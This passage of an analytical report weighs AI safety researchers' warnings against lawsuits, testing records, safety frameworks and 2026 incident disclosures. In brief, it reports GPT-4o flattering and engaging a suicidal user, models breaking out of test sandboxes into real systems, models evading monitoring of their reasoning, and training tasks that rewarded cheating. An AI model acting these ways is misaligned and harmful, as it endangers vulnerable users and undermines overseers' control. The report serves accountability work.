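| OpenAI's public documents | The admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | Nothing beyond the admission, which OpenAI made in April 2025 |
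| Alice's chat records | Her conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025 | New evidence of how the model behaved, but not of why OpenAI released it |
| No stated source | Altman "personally overruled" his safety team | A new and serious charge, so far untested |

The lawyers rely on Leike's own line, so their argument is not independent evidence for his claims. They also get the order of events wrong. They write that Altman responded to the warning by promising to do more, and that OpenAI then broke the promise by rushing GPT-4o to market. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, four days before Leike's posts and Altman's reply.

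All 16 footnotes in the part of the complaint about OpenAI's history and GPT-4o's launch cite news reports, eight articles in all. Some of these articles concern other events. In a paragraph about the departures that followed GPT-4o, the lawyers write that Altman had "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches, but their source is a Bloomberg article from November 2023, six months before the launch. They also quote a tester who called the reduction in testing time "reckless," but that quote comes from an April 2025 *Financial Times* article and is about o3, a later model.

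The articles about the Musk trial are more useful. The lawyers cite *The Guardian* for Murati's testimony that Altman lied to her about a model's safety review, and Bay City News for Toner's testimony that Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without review by the Deployment Safety Board. If those accounts are accurate, the trial included direct testimony about a skipped review, as well as the hypothetical that Musk's lawyer put to his expert.

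Some of the same lawyers wrote Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* for a man who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. It describes the launch in almost the same words, so the two complaints are not independent sources.

Alice's conversations with ChatGPT are the most valuable part of the Carrier complaint. Her lawyers chose the excerpts, but OpenAI could expose any serious distortion by producing the rest. The lawyers allege that in 2025 the chatbot repeatedly ended its messages by inviting her to keep talking. When Alice objected to crisis lines, it stopped recommending them and echoed her criticisms. If the excerpts are representative, the model was still agreeing with a user in danger two months after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update and promised to do better.

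The same records weaken the complaint's account of the launch. GPT-4o became Alice's default model in May 2024, yet her lawyers write that ChatGPT replied appropriately throughout that year, and they blame later updates for the change. By their account, the version OpenAI tested in a hurry was not the one that failed her. Longer testing in 2024 might have revealed a weakness that the updates made worse, but the complaint contains no evidence of that.

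### The week of testing before the launch

The claim about hurried testing comes from a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, and testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite employees' complaints.

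OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the model before the testing began. One of the three complained that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch," and added, "We basically failed at the process." Carrier's lawyers quote the first remark without a footnote, and their next footnote cites the *Financial Times* article, so a reader trying to trace the remark would go to the wrong newspaper.

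OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process," though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously on its behalf, conceded more. He confirmed that the evaluations took place in one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but the timing had been "squeezed." It was "just not the best way to do it," he said, and the team had afterwards told itself not to do it again.

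He also described preparations that the lawsuits leave out. He had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed on a fallback with Murati and other leaders: if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs for a few weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback partly answers the complaint about the party, because with another version ready, OpenAI could plan a launch before it had the results. The people upset about the invitation may not have known about the fallback.

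The one-week test is therefore confirmed, as is the time pressure. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, put the testing period at nine days. The two figures may be consistent, since a working week plus the weekends on either side is nine days. The employees who objected and the preparedness team's representative disagree about whether a week was enough, so it is disputed whether OpenAI cut corners. Even the employees who objected had expected the model to pass.

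Saunders had made a related claim in a podcast, saying he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left in February 2024, so he cannot have been describing GPT-4o's final tests. Because those tests came later, they support his claim better than a colleague's memory of the events he saw would. The confirmed facts show the rush he described, but not that the work was poor.

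The tests also have little to do with the harm in these lawsuits. OpenAI designed them to detect catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. They did not measure whether GPT-4o would flatter a lonely user or keep a suicidal one talking, so six months of the same tests would probably not have helped Alice Carrier or Adam Raine. The plaintiffs in the November suits say OpenAI had internal warnings about sycophancy before it released GPT-4o, but the *Post* reported none. The documented internal doubts about sycophancy concern the April 2025 update.

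Held said that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future, but the tester who complained to the *Financial Times* about o3 the next spring evidently thought it had not. Because that remark was about o3, it is out of place in a legal complaint about GPT-4o, but it suggests that the pressure on testing continued after Leike resigned.

### OpenAI's published rules on suicide

In an amended complaint of October 2025, the Raines also alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its instructions on how its models should respond to users who talk about suicide. Anyone can check this allegation, because the instructions are public. In 2022, OpenAI instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, it replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, which instructed the model to stay in the conversation, respond supportively and encourage the user to seek help. The family alleged that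 in February 2025 OpenAI also moved suicide from its list of disallowed content to the subjects that require extra care.

The wording did change, which confirms that part of the allegation. It is less clear whether the change weakened the protection. Both versions of the Model Spec forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm, and a flat refusal may be a poor response to someone in crisis, who could feel dismissed and stop asking for help. The Raines' argument about long conversations is stronger. An instruction to stay in the conversation is safe only if the model's other safeguards keep working, and OpenAI wrote in August 2025, in a post that Lines's lawyers quote, that those safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges."

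The documents do not show why OpenAI changed the rules. The family believes the company wanted to keep people engaged, but it may equally have acted on advice that refusals do harm. Evidence for either explanation would be in drafts and internal discussions of the Model Spec.

### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI answered the Raines in court in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards, in violation of OpenAI's terms of use. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

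Causation is difficult to prove in all of these cases. Alice Carrier had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school and was in a painful conflict with her partner, and Lines had bipolar disorder. OpenAI can argue that they might have come to harm even without ChatGPT. California law generally requires plaintiffs to show that a defendant's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause. Medical records and the timing of the conversations will matter much more to that question than anything Leike wrote.

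The misuse defense depends largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the use. OpenAI tested its models' answers about suicide before release, so it expected such conversations. It may still be able to argue that it could not have foreseen the particular way a user got past the safeguards.

The chat records partly support the defense that safeguards existed. The Carrier lawyers themselves say that ChatGPT gave Alice a crisis number and told her it would not help her die. But it did so inconsistently, and counting the times a chatbot recommended help does not show how it behaved the rest of the time.

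In the shooting cases, OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to act. It told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025 was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, The San Francisco Focal reported. A company can be strictly liable for a defective product, so plaintiffs need not prove carelessness. If ChatGPT is a service, they will have to prove negligence. That claim would be easier for OpenAI to defend against, but the court would have to look harder at how carefully the company behaved, and OpenAI might have to defend its testing in more detail.

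### The rulings so far

The known rulings concern procedure or temporary protection, and none has decided whether GPT-4o was defective or whether OpenAI was negligent. Murphy's February 2026 order found only that the 12 cases were complex and suitable for one judge. In August, Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

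A federal ruling in April attracted more attention. It came in a lawsuit brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Adams's estate had already sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case.

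Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit on April 13. Under the Colorado River doctrine, a federal court may in exceptional circumstances defer to a state court that is hearing much the same dispute. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that he found too little overlap between the two cases, partly because they alleged different harms. He did not decide whether the allegations about ChatGPT were true, although the headline of The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* makes the ruling sound like a defeat on the substance.

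That month a San Francisco judge also ruled in favor of a woman who said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protected her while the case continued and did not settle who was at fault.

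### What discovery could reveal

Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, could settle several of these disputed claims. Carrier's allegation that Altman personally overruled the safety team implies that somebody asked for more time and that he said no. A message containing that refusal would confirm the allegation, while emails showing that the preparedness team's members had accepted the schedule and the fallback would undercut it. OpenAI should also have the test results and the risk scorecard that it gave its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews them.

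The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in November 2025 to expect terabytes of data and numerous depositions, which are interviews under oath before trial. Murphy's order paused the 12 cases until a judge took over the coordinated proceeding. Until then, the parties could not file motions to force each other to produce documents.

Evidence that OpenAI hands over may not become public. Courts commonly issue protective orders, which let the lawyers read confidential documents but not publish them. OpenAI would probably seek one to protect its testing methods, and the families to protect their medical records. Documents usually become public when a party relies on them in open court, which is how the public learned of Sutskever's and Murati's testimony in the Musk case.

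A settlement could prevent that, because it would end a case without findings and could require both sides to keep quiet about what they had learned. Families may have good reasons to accept one, including money and an end to the strain of the case. State attorneys general settle too, as they did with Meta in August 2026 over similar claims about harm to young people. With 33 coordinated suits and nine states involved, OpenAI would have to settle many cases to keep all of its records out of court, but it could settle the few closest to trial. As of early December 2026, Schulman does not appear to have set a date for the first trial.

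## Published safety documents: late reports and changed commitments

A settlement can keep a lab's internal records private, but labs also publish safety documents. A system card, which Google and xAI call a model card, accompanies a model and describes its safety tests and their results. A safety framework sets out a lab's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

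Outsiders can compare a company's published safety commitments with its later releases. In August 2025, xAI committed in a published framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9 percent. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, reports that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that helped compile "The OpenAI Files," but readers can make the comparison without relying on the group, because xAI supplied both the limit and the score.

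Published safety documents allow only a limited check, because each lab chooses its own rules, runs most of its own tests and writes its own reports. An outsider can see that a report is late or lacks a promised result, which is evidence of weak disclosure, but cannot tell from the publication date whether the testing itself was poor.

### The complaint that testing was getting shorter

In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the *Financial Times* that they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months.

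The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes two more specific complaints. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to see what someone determined to build a biological weapon might get out of them, but the sources said it had done this only for older, weaker models. OpenAI also ran tests on "checkpoints," intermediate versions of a model still in development, and a former technical employee called that bad practice.

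Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard required the special training. In this account, the company did not deny that testers had less time.

The evidence therefore corroborates the claim that testing got shorter, and OpenAI's preparedness team had already confirmed that it tested GPT-4o in a week. Whether the testing also got worse remains disputed. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so they lose nothing by finishing early. But experts still need time to probe a model by hand or design a test for a new danger. The comparison with GPT-4 may also be a little unfair to OpenAI, since GPT-4's testers probably had to invent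 much of the process during their six months.

Published documents help with only one of these complaints. In its safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI described how a specially trained GPT-4o had done on a biological task but gave no such result for a newer model, which supports the testers. The length of testing is harder to check, because a lab can list every test in a system card without saying how many days it allowed. OpenAI published the card for o3 on the day it released the model, within a week of the *Financial Times* article, but publishing a card on time doesn't show that the testing was unhurried.

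Kokotajlo told the newspaper that no regulation required companies to keep the public informed of their models' alarming abilities. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also included the comment. His claim was true in 2025, when the labs' promises about safety reports were nearly all voluntary.

### Which releases had their documents on time

At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies promised to publish safety reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI joined them in promising to publish and follow safety frameworks. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, Fortune (2025) cited both the White House promise and the 2024 summit.

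The table includes releases that drew complaints and others that labs documented on time.

| Release | Delay | What was missing | Promise concerned | Lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, February 2, 2025 | 23 days | System card | White House, 2023 | Said in the card that it had tested before launch |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | 22 days | Model card | White House, 2023; Seoul, 2024 | The release was "experimental" |
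| OpenAI GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | No separate card | System card | White House, 2023 | Not a frontier model |
| OpenAI o3, April 16, 2025 | None | – | – | – |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | None | – | – | – |
| xAI Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | 42 days | Model card | Seoul, 2024 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | None | – | – | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | None | Safeguards against misalignment | Preparedness Framework | The rule's wording was ambiguous |
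| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None | – | – | – |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 12, 2026 | 7 days, if it was a new model | New risk evaluations | Google's Frontier Safety Framework | It ran on a model Google had already evaluated |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | None | – | – | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6, July 2026 | None reported | Risk tiers | Frontier Governance Framework | "Confident" that it complies with the law |
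| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | None | Risk tiers | Frontier Governance Framework | The same |

Of the seven releases from 2025, three had a safety document on launch day, three got one between 22 and 42 days later, and GPT-4.1 never got its own. Among the six cases from 2026, only Google's document may have been late, by seven days. These counts suggest that clearly late documents have become less common, but they don't give an industry-wide rate, since the late cases are included here because somebody complained about them. In 2024, OpenAI had a longer delay, publishing GPT-4o's system card on August 8, 87 days after launch.

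Google's explanation was that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, but it promoted the model as its most capable and let the public use it, and users face the same risks whatever the label. OpenAI had a stronger argument about GPT-4.1, because the White House promise covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. But if that meant the frontier in July 2023, when the companies made the promise, GPT-4.1 was well past it.

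In 2026 the disputes were mostly about content. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on the point. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that kind of independence, which makes the exemption hard to verify. Adler and thezvi both found the rule clear.

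The case against Google is weaker. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which it had already evaluated, and later said it had run additional tests. When it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card a week later, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model. That is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it, and a model can also score higher by spending longer on each puzzle.

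### Disclosure becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these promises legal requirements. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It lets the companies set the standards. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called this a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

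To comply, OpenAI published a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. In it, the company said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. By mid-September, OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI.

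OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had evaluated all three models under that framework. But this older framework cannot fully replace the new one. It has no category for loss of control, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk under it.

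OpenAI gave the public some information about loss of control in its *Safety overview* of Astra, which ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, dates to September 3. The company disclosed that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning when told to try, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. These findings are useful, and the first is unflattering to OpenAI, but readers still cannot tell which tier Astra belongs in or which precautions that tier requires.

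OpenAI's own documents confirm that the tiers are missing, but the alleged breach of the law is untested. In September, California subpoenaed OpenAI about a cyberattack that its models had carried out during testing that summer. The state added that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued over the attack in November, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

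SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. This requirement helps the regulator more than the public. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

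### Sharma's letter and Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the RSP, which contains Anthropic's detailed promises but is voluntary. Anthropic could therefore rewrite the RSP when it wanted to, and did so two weeks after Sharma resigned.

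In his letter of February 9, 2026, Sharma wrote that he had seen how hard it is to act on values, both in himself and in the organization, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." He cited no specific incident or decision, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*, so nobody can check the letter against a particular event.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the closest thing to a test of the departing researchers' claims. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. On February 24, Anthropic released version 3.0 without that commitment. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also reclassified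 protection against state-backed theft of its models as a recommendation for the whole industry.

The revision also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult." Two weeks later, the company dropped the threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. This change fits Sharma's description better than any other part of the revision.

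But Anthropic also kept a promise that February. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had said it would report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, although it interpreted the RSP as not requiring one.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found the thresholds much blurrier than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had been inconclusive. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which had called its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible."

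Another problem, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was that a model that crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." In the same passage, which Gallagher quotes, he said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

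Even while defending the company, Karnofsky described the kind of pressure that Sharma had complained of. Together with Anthropic's account of why it could not keep its earlier promises, this confirms that commercial pressure influenced its safety decisions. It does not show that Sharma had the RSP in mind. Anthropic must have been working on the new version before he left, and he may have known about it, but he didn't mention it in his letter.

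It is disputed whether Anthropic set aside "what matters most." The company argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments. Williams and Freund point out that the pause was never unconditional. Since 2024 the RSP had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They fault the company for letting people think the promise was firmer than it was, but they prefer an honest revision to a promise it would not have kept.

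That is a reasonable defense of the change, but it doesn't contradict Sharma. He wrote that living by the company's values was hard, and Anthropic explained why it had found one of its main commitments too hard to keep alone. Anthropic had already made a smaller change in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It considered the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months.

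The new policy also added some duties. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its view of the overall danger from its models, and the outside evaluation group METR has since reviewed part of one. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. The new policy did not weaken any existing safeguard. In April, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remained free to pause, but it did not promise to do so. The policy has kept changing, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

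### Brundage's claim that no lab was ready

When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that no leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. By readiness he meant being able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems." He knew the published documents well because his teams had driven the first several OpenAI system cards.

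He separated this from the question of whether the labs were on track to be ready in time, which he left open. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction and welcomed the company's growing investment in safety culture. His claim was therefore milder than Leike's, though many later retellings leave out his qualifications.

The most detailed later evidence is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a study by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave their reasons and suggested an improvement.

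Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Most companies scored near zero on plans for finding dangers that nobody had yet identified, and all scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. The companies also tended to use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether a company broke a commitment.

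Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a score of 18 percent does not measure how safe a lab is, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and that the practices they used as a standard come from mature industries that had decades to develop them. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of the RSP, so it does not reflect the changes of February 2026.

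The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers more than the frameworks, judges them similarly. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth." Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse part of the RSP revision.

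The frameworks were still this incomplete more than a year after Brundage left, so it is very unlikely that the labs were ready in October 2024. Anthropic came close to admitting that it was not ready when it said it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. This evidence corroborates Brundage's claim, but the claim carried little risk of being wrong, since hardly anyone is fully prepared for a technology that does not exist yet.

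The question he left open has since become more pressing. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "critical," meaning the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. The same month, the company split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. It was the third safety team OpenAI had broken up since May 2024.

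Such a team's work can continue elsewhere. Brundage wrote in 2024 that he was transferring some of his projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a new team. By September 2026, Achiam had also left OpenAI, as had Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests.

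## Incident reports and outside evaluations: warnings about Anthropic and xAI

Incident reports describe what a lab's models did, rather than the tests and intentions covered in its safety documents. Anthropic published several in the summer and fall of 2026, but some came out before Coxon resigned on September 8, so only the later ones can be used to test his warning. A scandal over images made by Grok likewise came before former xAI employees' complaints.

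### What Coxon claimed

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, not on safety. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," meaning AI that designs its own more capable successors. Fortune reported that he also said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

Coxon's most alarming claim was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He made it in a post reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), adding that executives who chose their words to sound sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Because the claim is about what staff believe now, surveys or testimony could check it before 2030.

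Coxon accused the two labs of different failings. At OpenAI, he wrote, staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." At Anthropic they understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. That fits his remark to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead. He objected to Anthropic's decision to compete at all, and a record of a skipped test could not prove or disprove that objection.

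### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said companies kept building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

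The two replies corroborate Coxon's claim that people at the labs fear a catastrophe. Hubinger and Marks were describing their own views and those of people they work with, so they did not depend on Coxon for the information. But neither supported his date, since Hubinger's decade runs to 2036 and Marks gave no year in the remarks Nolan quotes. The fear is also less secret than Coxon's wording suggests. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

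Few companies would advertise that they have no plan, so a wish to make products sound powerful is a poor explanation of Hubinger's reply. Skeptics have long suspected that motive when labs talk about extinction.

Anthropic's official response was much blander. It told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post collecting the reactions (paddo, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. On September 13, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But he did not adopt Coxon's suggestion that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, and wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training.

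### What the public already knew on September 8

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises that should have been offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated both companies' disclosures as part of the same problem, labs' failure to secure their test environments. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported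 another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

These disclosures came too early to test Coxon's warning, as did some evidence in Anthropic's favor. Eight days before he resigned, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and had halted its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work and had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month.

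Anthropic also admitted in the post that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training exercises "faster than our systems could vet them," which fits Coxon's picture of a race. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises in use for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. Because the company then gave up some speed to repair its checks, the post could be cited as evidence either that the labs are reckless or that Anthropic is careful.

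### The chief executives call for a slowdown

Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days after Coxon resigned. In an interview published the next day, he said, "We need to slow down," CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call. Coxon did not start the discussion, since more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already asked in July for ways to slow automated AI development. His posts may have had little to do with the timing of Amodei's call.

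A lab head who says the industry is moving too fast supports the claim that it is racing, but he also has an interest in how it slows down. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

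Development did not visibly slow that fall. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, Nolan reported. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) attributed to METR an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. METR's estimate was narrower than that, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation organization Apollo Research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI systems doing research inside the company were probably contributing.

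In an October exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, Amodei also defended the decision to compete. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is "at the frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*; cited earlier as thezvi). Coxon had attributed nearly the same reasoning to the company. This confirms that Anthropic deliberately tries to stay among the leaders, which Amodei considers responsible and Coxon considers a gamble.

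Whether Anthropic puts competition above safety remains disputed. In the same exchange, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological misuse and a delay to its Mythos model. Calvin's list included the weakened Responsible Scaling Policy and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that comment better.

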